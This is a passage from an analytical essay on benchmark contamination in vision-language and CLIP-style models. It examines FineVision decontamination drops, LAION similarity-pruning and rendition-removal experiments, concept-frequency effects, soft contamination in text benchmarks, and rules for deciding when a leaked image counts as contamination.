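| FineVision | 1.02% | 49.6 | 1.6 | 48.0 |

These drops are several times larger than the shifts in most audits of CLIP-style models. They didn't change the order of the four mixtures, and FineVision's lead over Cambrian-7M grew from 5.0 to 7.1 points. But a two-point change in the gap would be enough to reverse the order of two mixtures with closer scores.

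The percentages in this table are shares of the training images, whereas the leak rates that Ramos and colleagues report are shares of the test images. A training mixture in which 3% of the images match a benchmark could contain half of one test and none of another, so the earlier limit, that 3% overlap adds at most 3 points, does not apply.

The number of matching images doesn't predict the drop either. FineVision's 1.02% amounts to about 176,000 images, compared with about 124,000 in Cambrian-7M and 61,000 in The Cauldron, yet FineVision had the smallest drop. All the models trained for 20,000 steps, so the share of matching images probably matters more than their number, because it determines how much of the training a model spends on them. But the share is only a rough guide, since The Cauldron had the highest share and Cambrian-7M had the largest drop.

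An earlier online article about the dataset, Hugging Face's *FineVision* (2025), gives the same match rates but somewhat different drops. It reports a drop of 2.78 for Cambrian-7M, compared with 3.7 in the paper, and 2.39 for The Cauldron, compared with 2.8. Neither version explains the change. The overall finding is the same in both, but differences of less than a point between mixtures don't mean much.

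### Lost copies or lost practice?

On this view, the drops show that the models had scored well partly because they had trained on test images. That follows only if removing the images didn't lower scores in some other way. Wiedmann and colleagues don't report a control run in which they removed the same number of random images, or repeated runs that would show how much the average varies by chance.

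One Hugging Face experiment comes close to a control. The team used other AI models to rate each question and answer in FineVision from 1 to 5, then trained models on versions without the low-rated ones. About 2.9% had the lowest rating for relevance, which is similar to the share of images removed from the older mixtures. Models did best when the team removed nothing. The team suggested that, with a large dataset and long training, removing samples may do more harm than leaving bad ones in. They compared these models by rank, so it isn't clear how many points the models lost from filtering.

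Removing random images as a control would probably cause only a small drop in scores, since it would take out just 2% or 3% of a large mixture. That still wouldn't settle whether leaked images inflate scores, because the matching images are not a random selection. FineVision includes training questions from ScienceQA, ChartQA, DocVQA and several other datasets whose test questions are among the 11 benchmarks. A dataset's own training images are the most likely to resemble its test images, and they are also the most useful preparation for its test.

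The search made this worse by flagging some images that were not copies. Wiedmann and colleagues show charts made from the same template but with different numbers, which their detector counted as matches. A model that trains on such a chart learns to read that style of chart, which is a legitimate skill. Removing the chart lowers the score without removing a leaked answer. The authors accept that a match doesn't prove contamination, so they released FineVision with the matching images still in it. Anyone who trains on the public version therefore uses the data that gave the higher score.

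*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a text-only language model, describes a comparison with the same difficulty. Decontamination also removed the benchmarks' training questions, including more than 60,000 for one test. Scores fell on some benchmarks but not on others.

A better control for the FineVision experiment would remove the same number of images from the same source datasets, but only images without a match in the test. If removing other ScienceQA images lowered ScienceQA scores just as much, the cause would be having less training data of that kind. If it lowered them much less, the matching images would have had an effect beyond that.

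ScienceQA would be the natural benchmark to examine first. The paper's appendix gives only an average drop for each training mixture, but Hugging Face reports results for two individual benchmarks. After the removal, ScienceQA scores fell by 14.49% on average, while scores on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell by 1.08%. If the first figure is in percentage points, ScienceQA alone lowered the average over 11 benchmarks by 1.3 points, more than half of the typical drop in that article.

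For comparison, the same team found that training in two stages instead of one lowered ScienceQA scores by 5% and raised OCRBench scores by 5%. The change on OCRBench after decontamination is therefore too small to interpret. The change on ScienceQA is almost three times as large as the effect of the training schedule, so something about the matching images clearly mattered for that test. The average drop mostly obscures this difference, and it does not mean that every benchmark lost two or three points.

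### From question datasets to web pages

The FineVision experiment supports the view that leaked images make scores misleading, but Hugging Face stresses that the team did not train on internet crawls. Each training sample has an image with a question and an answer, often written for a dataset that also has a test set. A scraped copy of a test photograph usually comes with alt text rather than a question and answer.

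Matching images are also far more concentrated in these mixtures than in LAION-400M. In the three older mixtures, between one in 33 and one in 47 training images matched a benchmark. In LAION-400M, the 2,281 leaked ImageNet photographs would be about one pair in 180,000 if each had a single match. The comparison is rough, because Wiedmann and colleagues searched for images from 66 benchmarks, not just ImageNet, and many web photographs exist in several copies. Still, test images make up a much smaller share of LAION, so a drop of 3 points is probably a poor estimate of how removing them would affect a LAION-trained model's scores.

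The two kinds of data overlap somewhat, because FineVision includes ALLaVA, which reuses LAION images with new questions and answers.

The experiment also can't detect contamination through the image encoder. Every model started with the same encoder, SigLIP 2, which Google had already trained on web images. If those images included test photographs, any benefit would have raised scores both in the runs with matching images and in the runs without, so the drops in the table don't include it.

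## The view that similar images matter more than copies

LAION-400M contains some copies of test images and far more images that only resemble them. Several connected studies, most of them by researchers in Tübingen, suggest that the similar images raise models' scores much more than the copies do. The studies focus on out-of-distribution tests, whose images are supposed to differ in kind from the training images. The main example is ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,889 sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Its builders intended it for models trained on ImageNet, which contains very few sketches, but a training set scraped from the web probably contains millions.

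### Accuracy rises with similarity

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared each test image with every image in LAION, using CLIP embeddings, and kept the highest cosine similarity. This value is the test image's nearest-neighbour similarity. For a test image t and a training corpus D,

s(t, D) = max cos(t, x), taken over all images x in D.

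A nearest-neighbour similarity close to 1 means that the training set contains a copy of the test image. On ImageNet-Sketch, a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches with a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1.

As with the leaked photographs, differences in difficulty between images could explain some of that 34-point gap. To separate difficulty from similarity, the team removed images from the training data and retrained the model. They started with LAION-200M, a half-size version of LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images, which gives almost the same accuracy. Removing the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on it far more than removing 50 million at random. Removing the 50 million least similar images had little effect on accuracy.

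The benefit of training on images close to a test seems specific to tests that resemble those images. On two tests of recognising digits, which look nothing like ImageNet, removing the training images closest to ImageNet's tests often raised accuracy. If those images were better training data for any purpose, removing them would probably have lowered it.

They also kept only the 100 million images from LAION-200M that were most similar to those in six ImageNet-style tests. A model trained on this subset averaged 50.71% on the six tests, compared with 50.67% for a model trained on all of LAION-200M. A model trained on another 100 million images, chosen by a general deduplication method that didn't use the tests, averaged only 43.7%. A developer could apparently gain seven points on a group of benchmarks by choosing training data that resemble them, and would probably keep most of that gain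 after removing the copies.

### Removing everything closer than ImageNet

For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed far fewer images. They wanted to know how well CLIP would perform if LAION contained no images more similar to the test images than those in ImageNet's training set.

The researchers first found the closest ImageNet training image for each test image and recorded how similar the two were. They call the full set of these values the similarity gap. They then compared the test images with LAION-200M and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than its closest ImageNet match was. They added ImageNet's training set to the remaining images, so that the closest matches were included, and trained a CLIP model from scratch on the combined data.

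Suppose the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a violin is a photograph with a similarity of 0.60. A LAION drawing of a violin with a similarity of 0.80 must be removed, but a drawing of a cello with a similarity of 0.58 can stay unless it is too close to another test sketch.

The team did this separately for each of the six tests, then for all six at once. The table gives results for three of the tests.

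| Images removed from the corpus | Number removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Too close to ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.62% | 49.58% | 72.74% |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Too close to any of the six tests | 12,352,759 | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

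Deleting 8.3 million images, about 4% of the corpus, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. Removing images close to three other tests, which consist of photographs, changed that score by less than 0.3 points, so the 5.4-point drop is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

Copies can account for less than half of the drop in accuracy. The team found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the sketches, or 3.1%. If the model got 69% of those sketches right and would have got none right without the copies, the copies added 2.1 points to its accuracy. Unless the search missed a great many copies, the rest of the drop must come from images that are similar but not copies.

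On ImageNet's validation photographs, the deletion had almost no effect on accuracy. The corpus still included ImageNet's own training photographs, which are very good preparation for this test and could have masked an effect, so the team repeated the experiment without them. Accuracy was 62.12% both before and after the deletion. This fits the suspicion that the leaked photographs in the previous section were mostly easier ones, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. Removing images close to other tests moved the same score by up to 0.6 points, and that variation could hide a real gain of a few tenths of a point.

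### Why the pruned model still did well

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's success on sketches. For models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet's validation set predicts accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fairly well. A model that scores 68.34% on the validation set is predicted to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.78%, about 30 points more. The original model had exceeded its predicted accuracy by about 36 points, so pruning removed only 15% of that advantage.

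The two training sets were still far from equal. The procedure matched only the distance to the closest image and did not limit how many others could be nearly as close. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had about 8.9 million images within 10% of the permitted similarity, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The paper also acknowledges that deleting sketches of dogs left sketches of other animals and objects in the corpus. The pruning did not aim to remove all sketches, because it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph, for example, should count as one.

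### Counting the sketches that remained

A year later, members of the same group drew that boundary. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined training data for domain contamination, meaning the presence of the kind of image a test was meant to hold back. It focused on renditions, which include sketches, paintings, clip art and other graphics.

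To find them, one of the authors sorted 19,000 random LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. An image that keeps the fine texture of real things is natural, and one with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand is ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

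The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions. They then applied both to the corpus left after the 2023 experiment's pruning for all six tests. Renditions still made up 11.83% of it, compared with 13.86% of LAION-200M and only 1.18% of ImageNet's training images. The pruning had left roughly 22 million of the original 28 million renditions, or about four in five. Even counting only the images that the classifiers were most certain about, the pruned corpus had about 12 million renditions.

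This undermines the earlier comparison with ImageNet-trained models. The pruned model's training data contained no image unusually close to a particular test sketch, but it still contained far more sketches than ImageNet does.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then made the classifiers stricter so that they could train a CLIP model without renditions. They accepted an image only at a confidence level at which 98% of the accepted validation images were correct. At that level, the classifier for natural images recognised only 41% of natural images. This is a sensible trade because losing photographs only makes the corpus smaller, while letting in sketches would bring back the contamination. The resulting dataset, LAION-Natural, has 56,685,759 images. A second dataset, LAION-Rendition, has about 16 million.

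A model trained on 57 million images will do worse than one trained on 200 million, whatever the images show. The team therefore compared LAION-Natural with a random sample of the same size from LAION-200M. They also made mixtures of that size by replacing some of the natural images with renditions.

The table gives average accuracy on five tests of natural images and seven of renditions. The standard tests contain some images of the wrong kind. For example, the classifiers labeled almost 10% of ImageNet-R, a test of renditions, as natural. The cleaned tests leave out such images, along with those of uncertain kind.

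| Training set, about 57 million images | Natural, standard tests | Renditions, standard tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random part of LAION-200M | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Removing renditions from the training data lowered the model's accuracy on renditions by 18.7 points on the standard tests and by 21.8 points, more than half its score, on the cleaned ones. Its accuracy on natural images was nearly the same on the standard tests and 2.7 points higher on the cleaned ones, so the model had not become worse in general.

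Ambiguous images, such as collages, do not seem necessary for good performance on renditions. The random part of LAION contains many of them, but a model trained on the mixture, which has none apart from classification errors, does just as well. The experiment did not control which objects appear in each training set. However, missing objects are unlikely to explain much of the drop, since the model trained on LAION-Natural recognises photographs as well as the others do.

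The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, and the authors expect the same for larger sets. That is plausible, though the largest public corpora are about a hundred times bigger than LAION-Natural.

The paper's abstract says that training on web-scale data creates "the illusion of OOD [out-of-domain] generalization". This slightly overstates the paper's results. Every rendition test had at least 200 categories, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5% or less, but the model trained without renditions still reached 17.81%. The team also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs evidently improves accuracy on renditions, though much less than training on renditions does.

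### From sketches of cats to sketches of dogs

LAION-Natural removes every kind of rendition at once, so it can't show which kinds a model needs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models on photographs of all the categories in a test, added pictures in other styles, and measured accuracy on sketches of certain held-out categories.

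| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The other styles, and sketches of other categories in the test | 28.1% |
| The other styles, and sketches of categories outside the test | 36.9% |
| The other styles, and sketches including the held-out categories | 44.3% |

Sketches of other categories in the test did not help and may have done slight harm. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the categories that appeared as sketches in its training data. A model trained on sketches of cats but not dogs, for example, might label a sketched dog as a cat. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

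That model had never trained on a sketch of anything it was tested on, yet it gained 17.4 of the 24.8 points between the lowest and highest results. It generalised by combining what it had learned about the objects with what it had learned about sketches. This also helps to explain the 2023 result, where the pruned model kept most of its lead with millions of other sketches still in its training data. This kind of generalisation has limits, since models failed on very crude doodles even after training on all the other styles.

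*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that success on a new domain depends less on an image's similarity to the training images than on how well the model already matches the image to the name of its category. This finding helps identify images that a model handles badly, but it is less useful as a rival explanation, because the match may come from training on similar pictures with accurate captions, and the paper makes no assumption about its source.

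### How often a concept appears

A training corpus can prepare a model for a test by containing images in a similar style, but also by containing many examples of the same thing. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly objects such as "goldfish" or "butterfly". For each concept, they counted the pairs in each training corpus where the caption mentioned it and an automatic tagger found it in the image. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models on each concept.

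Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count. If f is the number of training pairs that show a concept, then

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ f,

where a and b depend on the model and its training corpus. Each tenfold increase in f adds about the same number of points, b. The table shows the pattern for two models, one trained on CC-12M, a collection of 12 million web images with captions, and one on LAION-400M.

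| Training pairs showing the concept | Accuracy, CC-12M model | Accuracy, LAION-400M model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.91% | 47.41% |
| 1–10 | 21.49% | 46.42% |
| 10–100 | 27.75% | 50.53% |
| 100–1,000 | 39.48% | 55.96% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 50.38% | 65.00% |

The CC-12M model's accuracy rises 28.9 points from the second row to the last, or about 9.6 points for each tenfold increase in training pairs. At that rate, a concept with 500 training pairs would need about 5,000 to gain ten points and about 50,000 to gain another ten. The LAION-400M model gains only about 6 points per tenfold increase.

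The top row is poor evidence that the LAION model can recognise things it has never seen. The model scored 47.41% on concepts counted as absent from its training data, slightly more than on those that appeared up to ten times. But Udandarao and colleagues warn that their counts miss some examples, so many of the concepts counted as absent were probably in the training data.

Concepts with more training pairs also tend to have more training images that closely resemble the test images, so the link between frequency and accuracy might only reflect similarity. To control for this, the authors removed 50 million similar images from LAION-200M and trained a new model on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell sharply, but its relationship with frequency remained. According to the paper's appendix, they chose the 50 million only for their similarity to ImageNet's validation set, but the results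 cover 17 classification tests. The control is therefore weaker for tests of subjects such as birds or aircraft, because close matches to those test images may have remained in the training data.

Rarer concepts also tend to be harder to recognize. Many of the rarest require fine distinctions, such as telling one species of finch or variant of an airliner from another, which would be hard for a model even with plenty of examples. On "Let It Wag!", a test built from 290 of the rarest concepts, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that gap is probably due to the fine distinctions. The gap was also smaller for larger models, so frequency isn't the only factor.

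*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends the pattern to pictures of several objects. How often each object appears separately in the training data predicts how well CLIP handles the combination.

A search for copies would not detect this kind of preparation, and it would not be sensible to decontaminate a corpus by deleting every image of a goldfish before testing a model on goldfish. The frequency results call the term "zero-shot" into question if readers take it to mean that a model is recognising something new.

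### The same problem in text

Tests for language models have a similar problem, but there researchers can define "similar" more exactly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or that supply what is needed to solve it. For instance, one test exercise requires a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same thing.

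They searched 1% of the data from the model's first training stage and all the data from the later stages, using embeddings to find candidates and another AI model to judge them. They found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming.

They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. A related test of detective puzzles showed no improvement. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark without getting better at the wider skill. The evidence that the wider skill didn't improve is thin, because the model was close to guessing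 on the detective puzzles and might not have shown an improvement even if the skill had improved.

The results also varied between benchmarks. Rewritten versions barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and some combinations of changes lowered accuracy. Rewritten versions of MBPP, a set of programming problems, raised accuracy by 7 points on the MBPP items without duplicates and by nearly 12 points on a separate programming test, which looks like ordinary learning.

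In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR items. After training on this mix, three models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the items without duplicates than after training on ordinary examples alone. The researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data, so they took the number of duplicates per item from MBPP. The experiment therefore estimates the possible effect of such contamination, but doesn't measure its effect on Olmo 3's published scores.

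Training on texts that had embeddings close to the test items, but were not duplicates, gave no clear gain, which seems to conflict with the work on images. For MuSR this is not surprising, because even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and were nothing like its problems. The comparison with sketches also isn't exact. A different sketch of a dog comes with the same question and answer as the test sketch, so it is arguably closer to a semantic duplicate than to a text on a similar topic.

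### Contamination, or what training is for?

A developer could reply that a large training corpus is meant to include sketches, paintings and rare birds, and that people who want a model to recognise sketches should train it on sketches. Spiesberger and colleagues consider this a fundamental objection to their own work, since developers may be trying to cover every common task in training so that little remains unfamiliar to the model. Whether wide coverage counts as contamination depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

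If a model saw sketches in training, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch does not support the claim that it generalises to new kinds of image. Models trained on LAION did see sketches, so domain contamination matters a great deal for this claim. The LAION-Natural experiment suggests that it accounts for about 22 of the 40 points that a model of that size scores on renditions. Deleting copies of the test sketches would correct very little of this effect.

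A defender of the claim could look for tests that the web has not covered. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that LAION already contains many blurred and noisy pictures, so an older test of such distortions is no longer new to models trained on it. They made six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants, which is evidence that some models can cope with unfamiliar images. However, the test covered only 16 broad categories, and the underlying pictures were ImageNet validation photographs, a very familiar kind of image for the many models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

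*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It describes vision-language models built from an image encoder and a language model that had both already learned a concept, such as a zebra. When the image-text pairs used to connect the two parts included no zebras, the combined model failed to detect them.

It may also be hard to say which data are new to a model. *OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data becomes ill-defined when training data are this broad. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) works around this problem by making CLIP forget certain domains and then testing it on them.

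Similar images in the training data mostly don't undermine the claim that a model is useful on common images. Someone who wants to sort drawings from the web needs to know how well the model handles such drawings. A model that learned from millions of them is better for the job, and a test on similar drawings measures this fairly, provided that copies of the test items don't distort the result. If all sketches were removed from the training data, the score would be a worse guide to the model that people use.

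This defence works only if the benefit extends beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that it does for some text benchmarks, but the evidence that it does for renditions is fairly good. The seven rendition tests come from three separate projects and cover several styles, and accuracy was much lower on most of them when the training data had no renditions. The models seem to have learned to recognise drawings in general, rather than just those in one test.

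The defence also holds only if the test resembles the intended use. The frequency results suggest that a good average can hide poor accuracy on rare things, and a birdwatcher may care more about those than about common ones. Spiesberger and colleagues add that even perfect coverage may not amount to real generalisation in practice.

Comparisons between models can confuse how well a model performs with how well its training method handles unfamiliar images. CLIP scores far higher on sketches than a model trained on ImageNet, which is a good reason to prefer it when choosing a tool. But the higher score is weak evidence that CLIP's way of learning from captions copes better with unfamiliar images, because CLIP had trained on millions of sketches and the ImageNet model on very few.

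## Does it matter if only the image was seen, and not the answer?

A search for copies of test images shows which images a model trained on, but not whether the answers came with them. Researchers disagree about copies that came without answers. Ramos and colleagues count them as leaks, because a model may memorise features of an image and then do better when tested on it. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, normally keeps a copied image unless the accompanying text also matches the test. The choice affects how much contamination a team reports and how much useful data it discards.

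### One photograph in four tests

Suppose a scraper collects a photograph of a dog on a doorstep with the alt text "our terrier in Lisbon", and four benchmarks use the same photograph.

| Test | Correct answer | How much of the answer is in the alt text |
|---|---|---|
| Name the breed | Yorkshire terrier | Part of it |
| Name the country | Portugal | Nearly all of it |
| Find the matching caption | "A small brown dog sits on a stone step" | Only that there is a dog |
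| Count the flowerpots | 3 | None of it |

If 5 of the breed test's 40 breeds are terriers, a model that remembers only the word "terrier" improves its odds of guessing the breed from 1 in 40 to 1 in 5. The alt text doesn't mention Portugal, but a model trained on web text has probably learned that Lisbon is there, so the alt text comes close to a full leak for the country test. For the caption test, the leak is close to image-only, unless the benchmark's builders took their caption from the same page. The counting test has an image-only leak because its question is about flowerpots. If the question were about dogs, "our terrier" would strongly suggest that the answer is one.

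An image search would find the same match for all four benchmarks, so a team has to compare the training text with each one separately to find out whether the answer leaked.

### Country211 and Conceptual Captions

The leaks in Country211, the country-naming test, seem to be mostly of images without their answers, which may be why so much overlap raised the score by only 0.2 points. OpenAI's researchers read the training text for the overlapping photographs and found that it often didn't mention the location.

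This is partly because a Flickr photograph can have a known location even if its owner never typed the name of a place. *YFCC100M* (2015), which describes the Flickr collection behind Country211, lists location as a separate field from the title, description and tags.

The gain on the overlapping images is small, about 0.9 points, but it could be much larger on those whose accompanying text named the place. If one in ten of the overlapping images had such text, and only those helped the model, the gain on them would be about 9 points.

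OpenAI's audit doesn't report separate accuracies for images whose text identifies the country and images whose text doesn't. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) sorts the records in five image-text collections by whether the caption and other text are enough to identify a country. Researchers could sort Country211's overlapping photographs the same way and compare accuracy between the two groups to see how much the place names matter.

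*Conceptual Captions* (Sharma et al., 2018) extracted its captions from billions of web pages, so a scraped page can supply the answer as well as the image.

The caption's wording may still differ from the original alt text. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the builders also replaced specific terms in the alt text with more general ones. For example, "Our terrier in Lisbon" might become "terrier in a city". Training on the original would expose a model to the caption's content but not its exact wording.

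Google keeps about 12,500 test examples secret so that the test stays "completely blind", according to its *Conceptual Captions* page. This prevents anyone from copying the answers from the benchmark, but the original web pages are still public, and a scrape could collect both an image and its answer from them. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images from five other benchmarks but not from this one, so their figures don't show how common such leaks are.

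Accuracy was higher on Flickr30k images that had identical copies in the training data. This is the best available hint that training on an image can help a model even without the answer, because a scraped copy would normally come with different text. But the copied photographs may have been easier than the rest. The search also compared only images, so it can't rule out that some copies came from pages that also showed the dataset's captions.

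The same uncertainty affects the 14-point advantage on leaked ImageNet photographs. Ramos and colleagues note that zero-shot training doesn't use ImageNet's labels. But alt text often contains the same word as the label, so some of those leaks are probably closer to full leaks than to image-only ones.

### Leaks with the wrong answer

A full leak can lower a score if the answer in the training data differs from the test's. Ramos and colleagues found this with ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Of the 789 validation photographs with identical copies in the training set, 98.61% had a different label there.

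| Validation photographs | Number | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.37% |
| Identical copy in training, same label | 11 | 100% |
| Identical copy in training, different label | 778 | 29.18% |
| Identical or near-identical copy, same label | 812 | 96.06% |
| Identical or near-identical copy, different label | 868 | 30.99% |

Leaving out the 789 identical copies raises the score by about 0.8 points, from 80.37% to 81.18%. This supports the earlier explanation for an odd result from Kolesnikov and colleagues, whose ImageNet-trained model got only about a quarter of the overlapping images right.

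The perfect score on 11 photographs is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model with 81% accuracy would get all 11 right about one time in ten. The 96% accuracy on 812 photographs is much stronger evidence, although those photographs may be easy ones.

The low accuracy on photographs with conflicting labels also has two possible causes. The model may have learned the training label, or the photograph may show two objects, such as a desk and a monitor. A model that had never trained on such a photograph might choose either object, which alone would limit accuracy to about 50%. The observed 29% is well below that, which suggests that the model had learned the training label. Counting how often its wrong answers matched that label would be a more direct check.

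Conflicting labels are much less common among near-identical copies than among identical ones. The last two groups in the table seem to include the identical images, and subtracting those leaves 801 near-identical photographs with the same label and 90 with a different one. Perhaps ImageNet's builders removed exact duplicates within each category, so that most of the remaining exact duplicates were in different categories.

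The effect of overlap therefore depends on the text that came with each copy. As before, let p be the share of test items that overlap. Among those items, let a be the share whose training text gave the right answer and c the share whose text gave a wrong one. Then

inflation = p × [a × g − c × h + (1 − a − c) × e],

where g is the gain from a right answer, h is the loss from a wrong one, and e is the effect of the image alone, all in percentage points. For the identical ImageNet copies, c is 98.61%, so the total is negative.

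The dispute about image-only leaks is over the size of e, the number of points a model gains on test images it saw in training. On Country211, e was probably below one point, assuming that the overlapping photographs were about as difficult as the others and that few came with a wrong location. On Flickr30k, it could be as high as 12 points if the overlapping images were no easier than the rest. The value of e probably varies from test to test.

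### Removing a copy only when the text matches too

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), DatologyAI's report on training vision-language models, argues that an image match or a text match alone is misleading. Different datasets often reuse a photograph with new questions, and those questions are useful for training. A question such as "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated charts. DatologyAI therefore removes a training item only if both its image and its text match a test item.

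The procedure has two stages. The first uses DINOv2, an image encoder, to compare each training image with every test image. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.95, the item stays in the training data. If it is 0.95 or more, the item goes on to the second stage, which compares its question and answer with those of every test item. The comparison uses runs of four consecutive words, or three if the test item has fewer than ten words:

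text match = (runs in the test item that also occur in the training item) / (all runs in the test item).

Training items with a result of 0.8 or more are removed. Dividing by the number of runs in the test item, rather than the training item, makes it possible to find a test question inside a much longer training text.

Suppose the test item for the dog photograph is "How many dogs are on the step? One", which has eight words and therefore six three-word runs. A training item with the same photograph and the text "What breed is the dog on the step? Terrier" shares only one of these runs, "on the step", so its text match is 1/6 and the procedure keeps it. An exact copy of the test question and answer scores 6/6, so the procedure removes it.

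The same calculation shows that, with one-word answers, the procedure mostly checks whether the questions are worded the same. A training item with the right question but the answer "Two" shares five of the six runs and scores 0.83, so the procedure removes it, although it would have taught the model a wrong answer. The procedure also keeps a reworded item that teaches the right answer, "What number of dogs can you see on the step? One", because it scores only 0.33.

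The search is also looser than the rule it implements. The rule requires the image and the text to match the same test item, but the second stage searches all the test items again. A chart could therefore be flagged because its image matches one test item and its standard question matches the text of another. DatologyAI did this because several test questions may share one image, and it preferred some false alarms to missed leaks.

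DatologyAI makes exceptions for some benchmarks. It lowers the text threshold when test items contain long blocks of facts or standard instructions. When the answer isn't text and there is no useful text to compare, it uses the image alone, with a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.995. This applies to RefCOCO, which asks a model to locate an object in a picture, and to most tests of scenes and spatial relations.

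Wiedmann and colleagues flagged any training image in FineVision with a similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image, whatever the text. FineVision has about five question-and-answer turns per image, so deleting a flagged image would typically delete several questions, most or all of which may differ from the test's.

Some teams check only the text. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had AI agents choose training data and rejected any selection that shared exact or long matching passages with test questions and answers. The three rules lead to different decisions about the dog photograph:

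| Training item | Image-only rule | Text-only rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photograph, same question and answer | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Same photograph, different question | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Different photograph, same question and answer | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Same photograph, alt text "our terrier in Lisbon", tested on the country | Remove | Keep | Keep |

The last row shows a problem with applying the joint rule to scraped data. The alt text reveals the country but shares no run of words with a question like "In which country is this?" and its answer, "Portugal". DatologyAI designed the rule for training data that already consist of questions and answers, where a leak is more likely to repeat the test's wording.

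The joint rule removed 0.19% of DatologyAI's training documents, compared with FineVision's 1.02%. The two teams used different training data, benchmarks and image encoders, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the rule. DatologyAI also applied the rule to the training data for every model it trained for the comparison, so the results don't show how much the removed items would have raised scores, or how much the remaining image matches raised them.

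To estimate contamination, I'd report how many test images were in the training data and how many of those appeared with text close to the test's.

 Neither count covers leaks that involve no image at all.

### Answering without the picture

DatologyAI acknowledges that its procedure can't remove anything a vision-language model's language model memorised during its earlier training on text. Researchers usually test for this memorisation by giving a model the questions without the images.

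*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) made this test well known. It found that GeminiPro, a Google model of the time, got 42.9% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, without seeing any of the images. Random guessing would get 22.1%. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- The model knows the answer as a general fact, as with "What is the capital of Nebraska?"
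- The question contains the answer, as with "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"
- The language model's training text included the question and answer.
- The later training on images and text included them.

To look for leaks in the later training, the researchers tested each vision-language model without images and compared its score with that of the language model inside it. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and 44.8% with them, while its language model alone scored 25.7%. The researchers took the 17.9-point gap between the two scores without images as a sign that test items had leaked.

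Much of that gap may have another cause. When the researchers first gave the language model two example questions to help it answer in the right format, its score rose to 35.1%, leaving a gap of 8.5 points. Even this smaller gap doesn't prove a leak, because training on images and questions also teaches a model how to answer multiple-choice questions.

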